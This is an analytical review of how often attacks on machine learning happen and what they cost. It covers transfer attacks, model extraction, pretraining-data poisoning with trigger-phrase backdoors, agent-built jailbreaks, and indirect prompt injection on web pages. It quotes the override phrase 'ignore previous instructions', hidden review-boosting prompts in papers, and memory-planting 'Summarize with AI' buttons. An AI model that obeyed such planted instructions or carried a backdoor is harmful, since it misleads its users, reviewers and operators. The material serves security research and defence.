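An attacker who can't study the target model has to develop the attack on a substitute. In most experiments on these "transfer attacks", researchers train both models on the same data, which an outsider would rarely have. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who lacks the target's training data, cannot query the target and has only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender. One of its examples is a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. A patient who wants drugs might try to fool the model, but couldn't practise on it and wouldn't know which categories of pain it uses.

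Richards and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition models, varying how many categories the two models shared and whether they had none, some or all of their training images in common. They then altered images to fool one model and tested them on the other. Raff and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate of 33% or lower, compared with 100% for an attacker with full knowledge. The original paper gives one higher figure, 35%, for models that shared half their categories and three-quarters of the images in those categories.

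If a success is worth $500 and an attempt costs $200, an attacker with full knowledge makes $300 on average, while one with a 33% chance of success loses $35. But the two attackers' success rates are not strictly comparable, because Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, and a model that is right 70% of the time can lose at most 70 percentage points. They also counted any wrong label as a success, whereas the patient in the hospital example needs a diagnosis of severe pain and would gain nothing from most other errors.

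The attacker also has trouble predicting the result. On three of the four main datasets, success was higher when the attacker and target had more data in common, but on the fourth it was lower. The number of shared categories had a similarly inconsistent effect, and Richards and colleagues could not explain either pattern. On the two larger datasets, results also varied more between repeated runs when the models had less in common. An attacker with one chance would have to plan for a result near the bottom of the range, which makes the attack less attractive than its average success suggests.

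This uncertainty offers only temporary protection. Richards and colleagues devised another version of the attack that needs about 100 times as much computation at each step, but its success barely depends on the number of shared categories. Attackers can test it on their own models to get a rough lower limit for their chance of success. The main remaining difficulty is probably the data, because an attacker would have to collect and label thousands of examples, whereas training one of the mid-sized models took about an hour and a quarter on a single graphics processor.

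In another test, Richards and colleagues hardened both the attacker's substitute and the target. The hardened targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, even though hardening is usually the best available defence. The gap was largest when the substitute and target shared few categories. A company that buys a hardened model because it did well in standard tests may therefore get less protection, or none, against an outsider who knows much less than the testers did.

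### The price of copying a model

Model extraction looks very cheap in the published experiments. Two 2020 papers, one by Yu and colleagues and one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, calculated what their extraction attacks would cost at the prices of commercial machine learning services. Both totals were a few dollars, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. These figures cover only the queries, not the researchers' time, and apply to copying one model that does one task.

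A commercial product may be much larger than the model copied in an experiment. Wallace, Stern and Song showed in 2020 that they could copy a machine translation model by querying it, and that the copy performed as well as the original service. Raff and colleagues object that this copy covered only one pair of languages, while such services offer more than 100 languages. A thief who wanted every pair would have to repeat the attack about 5,000 times and would need real sentences in each language to translate. At $10 a pair, the queries would cost about $50,000, and finding the sentences would probably cost more. Raff and colleagues conclude that a competitor would do better to build its own system.

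That conclusion depends on the competitor wanting the whole product. A firm that only translates contracts between English and German could stop after copying one language pair. The conclusion also depends on the cost of building a model independently, which is far higher for a leading language model than for the systems in these early experiments. AI developers have since reported commercial distillation campaigns against their models, so some firms have apparently decided that copying is worthwhile.

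### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn mostly from public web pages, so an attacker can reach their training data without breaking into anything. Earlier experiments measured poisoning by the share of the data that the attacker controls, typically 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

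*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce nonsense whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in its prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

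For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Souly and colleagues put that amount at about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, which is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

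Poisoning a commercial language model costs more than writing 250 web pages, because the attacker also has to get those pages into the training data. The experimenters put their documents in directly. If one planted page in 100 survived the filters applied to training data, an attacker would need 25,000 pages to get 250 through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through web crawling, extraction and quality filtering. It also reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection, so estimates based on Wikipedia cover a small part of the training data.

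The backdoor also has to survive post-training, in which developers make a model helpful and safe after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, but in a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that one way of writing the poison produced a backdoor that lasted through clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another produced a much weaker one.

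That experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, so it doesn't show that a few hundred documents would have a lasting effect. It also gave the model 32 tries and counted a success if any of them worked. With 32 tries, a backdoor that worked 5% of the time would succeed at least once in about 81% of cases. Counting success this way is reasonable for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but too generous for one who needs the backdoor to work on a particular occasion.

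The threshold of 250 is not fixed either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and found that 100 times more clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), however, adding clean examples eventually weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run reached a peak success rate of between 42% and 62%, even with as many as 400,000 clean examples. Attackers who contribute barely enough poisoned data therefore risk the developer diluting it, but they may avoid this by contributing several times as much.

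These experiments lower the estimate of how many documents an attacker needs, but leave the attacker's other costs uncertain. They also test backdoors that are easy to measure rather than profitable. A model that produces nonsense when given an odd phrase might be useful to an extortionist or a rival, but a thief would need it to do something more specific. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. The attacker must also pay at the start and then wait, perhaps for months, without knowing whether any developer has used the documents.

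### How far language models reduce the labour

Winning the phishing contest probably took mostly skilled work. Language models can now do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break published defences of image-recognition models without human help. The task was chosen because it seemed hard but manageable for the models of early 2025, and because a system that did it well would be producing research-quality results.

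*Claudini* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents developed attacks on language models without human involvement. The agents had a library of existing attacks, the results of those attacks and a program that scored new ones. They proposed methods, tested them and tried to improve on them. The best of their methods clearly outperformed more than 30 existing ones at jailbreaking and prompt injection. The agents did significantly worse without the library, so their success depended on earlier human research. Much of that research is public, so this is a small limitation for an attacker.

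The agents' attacks require full access to the target model's parameters. Attackers have this access to any model that can be downloaded, but for a closed model they would have to develop the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring. A criminal would also have to do more than find a better algorithm.

Cheaper labour doesn't necessarily make attacks on models more attractive than the alternatives. In the earlier example, a gang that could cheat a bank's customers by telephone needed 1,250 customer records before it was worth spending $50,000 to study the fraud model. If AI agents halved the cost of the study, the gang would need only 625. But if AI also made the calls, and cut the cost of each from $20 to $5, the number would rise to 1,000. The experiments on automation measure only the first change, but the gang's choice depends on both.

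### What researchers choose to test

Most experiments use models that nobody has a reason to attack. Of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 80% ran experiments on benchmarks and 20% on real systems. The benchmark category includes models that researchers built themselves from private data, and the real-system category includes popular models that anyone can download. None of the real systems was hidden from its users the way a bank's fraud model is. Image data featured in 63% of the papers, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers have an obvious motive.

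Benchmark results can overstate or understate how vulnerable a real system is. Chen and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that none of the existing methods for fooling a fully known model would work directly on the speech recognition systems they attacked. Nassi and colleagues made real cars with driver assistance stop by projecting human figures in front of them. The cars responded as their designers intended, so a test of whether the model labelled images correctly could have missed the problem.

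Even a perfect test on a real system doesn't measure what an attacker would gain. The researchers who stopped the cars gained a publication, and they didn't have to find a buyer or avoid the police. Someone else would need a reason to stop a particular car, and could also do it by putting an obstacle in the road. In another of the 88 papers, researchers fooled object detectors with projected light, using equipment that in some cases cost a few hundred dollars. That price helps in estimating the cost of an attack, but it doesn't show who would spend the money.

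Raff and colleagues give examples in which an attacker would probably choose an easier method. Researchers have shown that altering a medical scan can make a model give the wrong diagnosis. To do this undetected, an attacker would need access to the hospital's files, and anyone with that access could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. In another experiment, researchers designed a printed patch that prevents face recognition when worn on a hat. Raff and colleagues point out that the patch is conspicuous, so wearing it might attract a guard's attention.

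## What records from deployed systems show attackers doing

Records from deployed systems show what attackers chose to try when their own time and money were at stake, whereas in experiments researchers decide what to attack and how. Few companies publish such records.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether criminals use adversarial examples. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. They then turned to a security company with a commercial phishing detector. The detector consists of several image classifiers that identify logos, compare the appearance of pages and look for login forms, and together produce a score. The detector blocks or allows a page automatically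 if the score is clear, and a human analyst looks at the page if it is uncertain.

The study had three steps:

1. The researchers took the detector's logs for July 2022 and kept to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.
2. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages and asked of each whether it could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 that could, after about 4,600 pages.
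3. They examined these 100 to work out what had confused the detector.

The 4,500 or so discarded pages were just unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. Among the 100 pages kept, the most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers also left out the name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12) or stretched the real one (11). The counts for all the tactics add up to 147, which means many pages combined two or more.

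Apruzzese and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that none of this required an algorithm. Phishers have blurred, stretched and cropped images for decades to stop software from reading the text in them. These tricks still sometimes work, so attackers have little reason to try anything more elaborate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain, because a lucky guess can look the same as a computed change, and only the attacker would know which it was.

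The sample also omits the most important pages, those that fooled the detector completely. The detector passed them with confidence, so no analyst saw them. An attacker with a good algorithm would aim for that result. The 100 pages therefore fooled the detector only partly. They show that many phishers use crude tricks, but not that none use better ones. Such pages were also rare, with about 200 reaching the detector in a month if the other half of the uncertain pages were similar.

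### How Facebook makes its content models expensive to reach

In many research papers, a spammer sends posts to a content classifier, sees which ones it blocks and adjusts the next attempt. On Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for its parent company Meta, a spammer has to get past three other layers of defence first:

- The automation layer checks whether a program is behind an action. It blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time, which most trial-and-error attacks require.
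- The access layer checks whether the account is genuine. Posting needs an account, so a spammer must create fake ones, steal real ones or get hold of access tokens.
- The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach enough people.
- The application layer contains the models that judge content, for example by detecting nudity or hate speech.

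A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so they learn little about what to change. Facebook might also respond in different ways, by banning the account, removing the post, demanding proof that the user is human, or waiting. It may lower a mildly suspicious account's activity limit without telling the user.

These layers increase the resources an attacker needs for each query. The third-placed entrant in the phishing contest needed 608 queries to beat every detector. If Facebook banned each account after ten suspicious posts, the same search would use up 61 accounts, and some attempts would fail for reasons unrelated to the post's content. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the design but don't report how many attempts each layer stops, so the size of the effect is unknown.

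The first three layers do little to stop a real person who posts one forbidden picture from a real account. Most violations that reach the content models are small ones like this, committed by ordinary users. These users can reach the models for free, but they have few attempts and little to gain. Professional spammers have more to gain but must pay for access.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

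A language model that reads web pages has no such layers in front of it, so anyone who owns a website can address the model directly. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive of October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

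They sorted the instructions by apparent aim. Some have more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total. The last column is inferred from the aims.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Site owners who dislike scraping, pranksters |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Site owners and the people on their pages |
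| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 245 | Forums, employers, other site owners |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Unclear |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Whoever receives the promotion |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Thieves, curious experimenters |

Most of the people behind these instructions are site operators rather than criminals. In the web archive, operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Many want to stop AI companies from copying their pages, and a typical instruction is for the model to return a string of random numbers.

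Even the number of hosts probably overstates how many people decided to do this. One instruction, to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the total. Almost the same number of hosts use one type of hidden header, so a single operator or a widely copied server configuration may account for all of them. Overall, 54 templates cover 95% of the instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by giving 13 language models the pages that contained them, each in four formats, and asking for summaries. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models obeyed 8% of the time when they received only the plain text of a page, while the commercial closed models obeyed in 0.6% of all trials. Some instructions failed only because a page with all its code was too long for the model to process. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't measure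 how often an AI agent would make a payment or delete a file.

An attack that succeeds about 1% of the time can still be worthwhile because each attempt costs so little. Suppose a shop owner spends ten minutes, worth $5, adding a hidden line that praises the shop to a web page. If AI systems read the page 10,000 times in a year, the line works in 1% of those readings, and each success brings in $1 of profit on average, the line earns $100. It also needs no upkeep. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

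In a similar search published in April 2026, Google also found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen or several thousand. It saw little use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Low expected gain explains this better than the effort of writing such prompts, since attackers could simply copy the published ones. Google notes that until recently hijacked AI systems were often unreliable at carrying out malicious actions, and it expects more attacks now that the systems are more capable.

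A security company's records show a more harmful mix of attacks. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers aimed to destroy data in 14.2% of the cases it detected, to get past AI content moderation in 9.5% and to trigger payments in 6.2%. (A chart in the same report gives 5.5% for moderation, but the shares add up to about 100% only with the higher figure.) Khodayari and colleagues found that commands such as deleting a database made up about 1% of the instructions they counted. Unit 42's percentages cover only what a security product detected among its customers, and the report gives no totals, so they can't be turned into a rate for the web.

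The Unit 42 case with the clearest commercial motive was a page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount. Its author had hidden 24 instructions to approve the advertisement, evidently meant for an AI system that reviews advertisements. The instructions used invisible text, several languages and various encodings. A scam seller gains directly from each approval and can reuse the page, which would justify the extra work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked.

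### Job applications and papers under review

Job applicants can try the same trick on an employer's screening software. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promote a job candidate, on 40 pages across 23 hosts. Unit 42 describes a personal website where invisible text labelled the owner "extremely qualified". The applicant stands to gain an interview by adding one line of text, at the risk that a recruiter finds it. The true number of attempts could be much higher, because these counts cover only public pages. An applicant would do better to put the instruction in a CV, which goes straight to the employer and never reaches a web archive.

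Employers use hidden instructions too. Some recruitment forms contain a request that only an AI system would notice and obey, such as including a certain word in the answer, which exposes applicants who let an agent apply for them. Third-party content on large platforms held 2,124 of the instructions in the web archive, and Khodayari and colleagues list job postings as an example of such content. So on the public web, employers may well use the technique more often than applicants.

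Researchers who submit papers have a similar opportunity, because some reviewers hand manuscripts to a language model. *Publish to Perish* (2025) recounts that in June 2025 several manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for research papers, were found to contain hidden text meant for these models. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) counts 18 such papers. The list in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) shows that seven of them used the same sentence, which told the model to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. Three others asked the model to recommend acceptance for "exceptional novelty". The repetition suggests that authors copied from one another.

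There may be other cases, because an author could put the hidden text only in the reviewers' copy, which the public would never see. Collu and colleagues tested hidden prompts on four commercial language models, using 26 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. According to the paper *ChatGPT* (2025), their result shows that carefully written prompts can reliably change the tone of a review.

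Writing the prompt takes a minute, so the main deterrent is the penalty for being caught. Unlike a phisher, who can abandon a website, an author has signed the manuscript, and the evidence stays in the file. The attempt also fails if reviewers read the paper themselves. An author who values a publication at $10,000 and thinks the prompt raises the chance of acceptance by five percentage points expects to gain $500. If discovery would do $100,000 of damage to the author's career, the expected loss exceeds that gain once the chance of discovery is above 0.5%. Authors who tried it presumably thought discovery very unlikely or hadn't considered it.

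### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) described a way for companies to influence what AI assistants recommend. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations on other subjects.

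Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The count leaves out buttons that nobody shared by email, and it doesn't show how many people clicked. Microsoft also didn't measure how often the prompts changed a recommendation. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the behaviour no longer occurred when it tested again.

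These companies can create the buttons with free software packages and website plug-ins, which the makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". An attempt therefore costs them very little, whereas the gangs in the earlier example had to split the cost of studying a fraud model.

Unlike thieves, they also don't need to find a way to turn access into money, because a company that gets a recommendation already has a product to sell and a way to take payment. They risk little if caught, since the prompt resembles the tricks that businesses have long used to rise in search results. The harm falls on the assistant's user, who may buy a worse product without knowing why the assistant suggested it.

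### Visitors to exposed AI servers

A honeypot is a fake service that records what visitors do to it. Since it has no legitimate users, its operator can examine everything that arrives. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that several cloud companies offer ready-made installations, so people can easily expose a server to the internet by mistake. Elzer and colleagues cite a count of 152,137 exposed Ollama addresses over about a year.

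They ran four copies of the honeypot for 84 days from June 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The copies recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Few of these were attacks on a model in the sense that the attack would fail against other software:

| What visitors did | Recorded scale | Attack on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which models or software version the server had | 79% of interactions | No |
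| Sent simple sums, probably as a test | 31,703 prompts | No |
| Tried to download models to the server | 3,832 requests from 45 addresses | No |
| Gave file paths, such as those of stored passwords, as model names | 55 requests | No |
| Asked the model to repeat earlier text | 138 prompts | Yes |
| Asked for harmful content, such as drug recipes | 19 prompts | Yes |
| Wrote a demand for Bitcoin into a model's instructions | 27 requests | Borderline |

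The two clear cases make up about 0.05% of all interactions. Another 4,148 prompts were questions about the model or the system, including some attempts to get its hidden instructions. Counting all of these as attacks would raise the share to 1.5%, but the senders were probably only trying to identify the server in most cases.

Theft of computing time is a more plausible motive for much of the rest. Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others sent 9,621 prompts naming models that run on a paid remote service, which would have billed a real owner. In 172 cases, the visitor told the model to present itself as a better one, which would help someone sell access to a cheap model under a more expensive name. All of this is ordinary theft, and a cryptocurrency miner could use any server with a fast processor, whether or not it ran a machine learning model.

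Visitors also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Someone who controls a server and wants harmful text can run one of these models for free instead of trying to get around another model's safeguards. This may be one reason there were only 19 harmful prompts.

The honeypot can't show what happens when somebody wants to attack a particular model. It had no customers, secrets or reputation, so it mostly drew people who scan the whole internet for anything useful. It also had no language model behind it and could answer only simple prompts convincingly, so a visitor with a more serious plan might have left after the first strange reply. The interaction counts are also unreliable, because a single address sent 63,690 requests to one copy of the honeypot, more than a fifth of the total. Some visitors were legitimate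 research scanners.

Another honeypot, Yáñez and Tobón's HIVE-AI, imitated five AI services at one site and received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. That is about 830 a day, close to the 870 a day that each copy of the Ollama honeypot received. Yáñez and Tobón count these as attack requests, while Elzer and colleagues regard most of theirs as routine discovery. Most of the traffic may come from programs making a list of servers, so the totals could overstate how often AI services are attacked.

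### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The gradient of a model measures how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model's parameters, or a good substitute for the model, can compute the gradient and use it to find an input that the model misjudges. Much of the research on evasion relies on this method. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, uses the 100 phishing pages as its main evidence from criminals for the claim in its title.

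Later records appear consistent with it. Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the methods it saw for bypassing a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as pretending to be an administrator. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions told the model to do something else. However, they found these instructions by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and Google started from similar phrases. An attack optimised by an algorithm might contain no recognisable phrase, so both searches would have missed it. The web counts are therefore poor evidence that optimised attacks are absent, although they are good evidence that plain-language attacks are common.

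If the claim is nevertheless true, attackers may lack the skill or the access, or they may have easier ways to get what they want. Better tools should soon make computed attacks widespread if attackers lack the skill, but will change little if attackers have easier options, at least until defenders block those options.

The few cases available favour easy alternatives as the explanation. The winners of the phishing contest, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors and develop their attack on the copies. When they saw how few queries their rivals were using, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They had the skill to use an algorithm, but it would have needed too many queries under the contest's scoring. The seller of military glasses also made a considerable effort, but it went into 24 ways of hiding a plain request. Lack of access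 must matter as well, since a phisher can't compute the gradient of a detector without its parameters or a substitute. But a determined phisher could subscribe to the product and train a substitute on its answers, so access is partly a question of money and effort.

On this reading, the absence of computed attacks is weak evidence of how well a model would withstand one. If a company trains its detector to recognise blurred and cropped logos, those simple tricks no longer work. Some phishers may then find it worth the effort to compute an attack, while others would move to a victim with a weaker detector.

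For language models, whether an attacker optimises the wording at all now matters more than whether the method uses gradients. A phisher has to alter an image until a classifier misjudges it, but someone who wants to mislead a language model can write down what it should do. This takes no mathematics, and the same sentence can work on many models. Attackers can also optimise the wording without gradients. *Give a Positive Review Only* describes an attack in which a paper's author submits it with a hidden prompt to a substitute AI reviewer, has another model improve the prompt in response to the review, and repeats this until the rating is ten. The process is automated and needs no access to either model's parameters.

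Attackers may still have reason to optimise an instruction, because a plain one usually fails. Suppose a plain instruction works 1% of the time and an optimised one works 20% of the time but costs $5,000 to develop. A shop owner who earns $10 from each success would need AI systems to read the page more than 2,600 times before the optimised version paid for itself. A thief who could get $5,000 from an agent with access to a company's bank account would need only six readings. The thief is therefore more likely to use an optimisation algorithm, while a business that plants recommendations has good reason to stay with plain English.

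## What organisations report when they are surveyed

Surveys can include organisations that never publish records of attacks, but the answers depend on what employees noticed, remember and will admit. Many surveys cover what practitioners fear or how they have set up their systems, and fewer cover whether anyone has attacked those systems.

### The first interviews

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. They went through a list of attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning, six named model stealing, and only two named adversarial examples. (The published counts add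 up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

This question is about harm rather than likelihood, so an organisation that thought poisoning disastrous but very unlikely would have given the same answer as one that expected it within a week. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the Tay chatbot drew attention to poisoning, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay.

Most organisations weren't preparing for an attack. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect their models. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no start-ups, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

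Boenisch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners and found that their awareness of security was low, both in general and for machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners and found evidence of rudimentary attacks on machine learning. The interviewees often confused attacks on models with ordinary attacks, which makes it hard to count either kind by asking people.

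### How many practitioners had seen an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the survey asked them to describe the most severe case:

| What respondents described | Number | Share of all 139 |
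|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach, probably an ordinary one | 6 | 4.3% |
| Ordinary attack, such as cryptocurrency mining or a botnet | 4 | 2.9% |
| Too vague to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Five people therefore described an attack on machine learning, and ten described something that was certainly or probably ordinary.

Even five may be too many, because the respondents doubted that anyone had deliberately caused two of the three evasion cases. In those two, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths. In the third, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. One respondent who reported poisoning said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other poisoning case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.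 They hoped to keep their jobs, already had access to the data, and needed no technical skill.

The survey could also have missed attacks, because each person described only one case. Seventeen of the 24 had experienced more than one circumvention and eight had experienced more than four. Together they had seen at least 70. If criminals had taken over a company's servers, a respondent would probably have described that instead of a spammer who got past a filter. One respondent mentioned such a case only when asked about something else. Users had tried different comments to learn what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models, then shared what they learned.

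The survey covered only AI systems, so these figures don't show how attacks on machine learning compare with ordinary security incidents, such as ransomware on a payroll server. They also don't give a yearly likelihood, because the question covered any time in the past. For the next 12 months, 17.2% of respondents rated the risk of an attack as high or very high, and 49.6% rated it as low or very low.

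*Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the same survey, contrasts this with the work of Mirsky and colleagues. They reported that almost half of 102 cybersecurity organisations expected offensive AI within a year, but offensive AI includes criminals' use of AI as well as attacks on models.

Respondents who thought an attack was irrelevant to them often gave reasons that fit the payoff formula. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data (14 mentions). Respondents also doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the means (eight mentions). For model stealing, three respondents said they replaced their models too often for a copy to be worth much. These reasons are plausible, but they are defenders' guesses about attackers.

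### Why size and sector predicted nothing

Grosse and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect of an organisation's size, sector or experience with machine learning on how many circumventions its staff reported. They measured experience in stages, from evaluating possible uses to having had models in production for more than five years.

This hardly tests the theory that attackers go where the expected payoff is highest. Before the survey, the researchers calculated that 67 to 97 respondents would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their 139 respondents were enough for questions that used the whole sample, but the sector tests compared much smaller groups, such as 18 people in healthcare and 15 in IT security, with everyone else. Healthcare respondents reported an average of 1.0 circumventions each, compared with 0.44 for the others. The p-value was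 0.27, so a result at least as strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time if sector made no difference. Finance and insurance, where an attacker's gain is easiest to see, made up 5% of the sample, or about seven people, and the researchers didn't test it separately.

The tests also included every kind of circumvention, although only five of the 24 affected respondents had described an attack on machine learning. At the survey's overall rate of such attacks, a group of 18 respondents would include fewer than one victim on average. Even if the rate in healthcare were three times as high, there would be about a 13% chance that none of the 18 reported such an attack.

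Size and experience also do not measure what an attacker could gain. A small lender whose model approves loans is a more attractive target than a multinational whose models only forecast its own demand for supplies. To test the theory, a survey would have to ask what each model controls, who can reach it and what an outsider would gain by misleading it. The finding on size still gives some reason to doubt that big organisations have far more trouble with their AI systems than small ones, because that test used nearly the whole sample.

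Respondents who had experienced more circumventions reported more protective measures, such as security testing and plans for responding to incidents. Organisations may add protection after an attack, but those with more protection may also notice more attacks. If so, the survey's measure of exposure partly reflects how closely organisations look for attacks.

### How much access outsiders have

In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners which parts of one of their AI projects a third party could reach. The researchers compared the answers with the access that six kinds of attack require, including attribute inference, in which the attacker uses a model's parameters to work out a property of its training data.

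| Attack | What the attacker must be able to reach | Respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the parameters | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
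| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against some of the systems, but outsiders usually had limited access. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders only send queries and see the answers, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access.

Academic papers often assume that attackers have more access to training data than organisations report. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. When the survey asked what share of each project's training data came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, 30.3% of respondents said none and 20.4% said less than a tenth. At most 10.7% gave a share between 10% and 30%, the range used in most of the papers. This mismatch matters less if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough for an attack, as they were in later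 experiments on language models by Souly and colleagues.

The 6.6% figure for poisoning understates attackers' opportunity because it covers only direct access to the finished dataset. Among respondents who kept that dataset closed, only 47.1% said they used no public data. An attacker might be able to poison the others' data at its source.

Papers on attacks also make unrealistic assumptions about how many queries an attacker can make. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries over a model's lifetime, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, 13.3% set a limit of 100 or more, and 15.6% set no limit. The attacks in eight of the 11 papers on evasion by querying needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and those in 26 of the 40 papers on model stealing needed more than 1,000. The third-placed entrant in the phishing contest used 608 queries, which would have been possible against between 24%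 and 29% of the respondents' systems.

Real attackers probably have more access than the survey suggests. Grosse and colleagues treated a company's clients, like its employees, as inside its access controls, and counted only what outsiders could reach. But an attacker can often become a client by buying a subscription. The percentages are also shares of all 271 respondents, including those who skipped the relevant question (19.1% for the question about query limits).

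The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about organisations that use someone else's language model, many of which now face prompt injection. The researchers also asked whether respondents had experienced an attack, but the paper doesn't include the answers.

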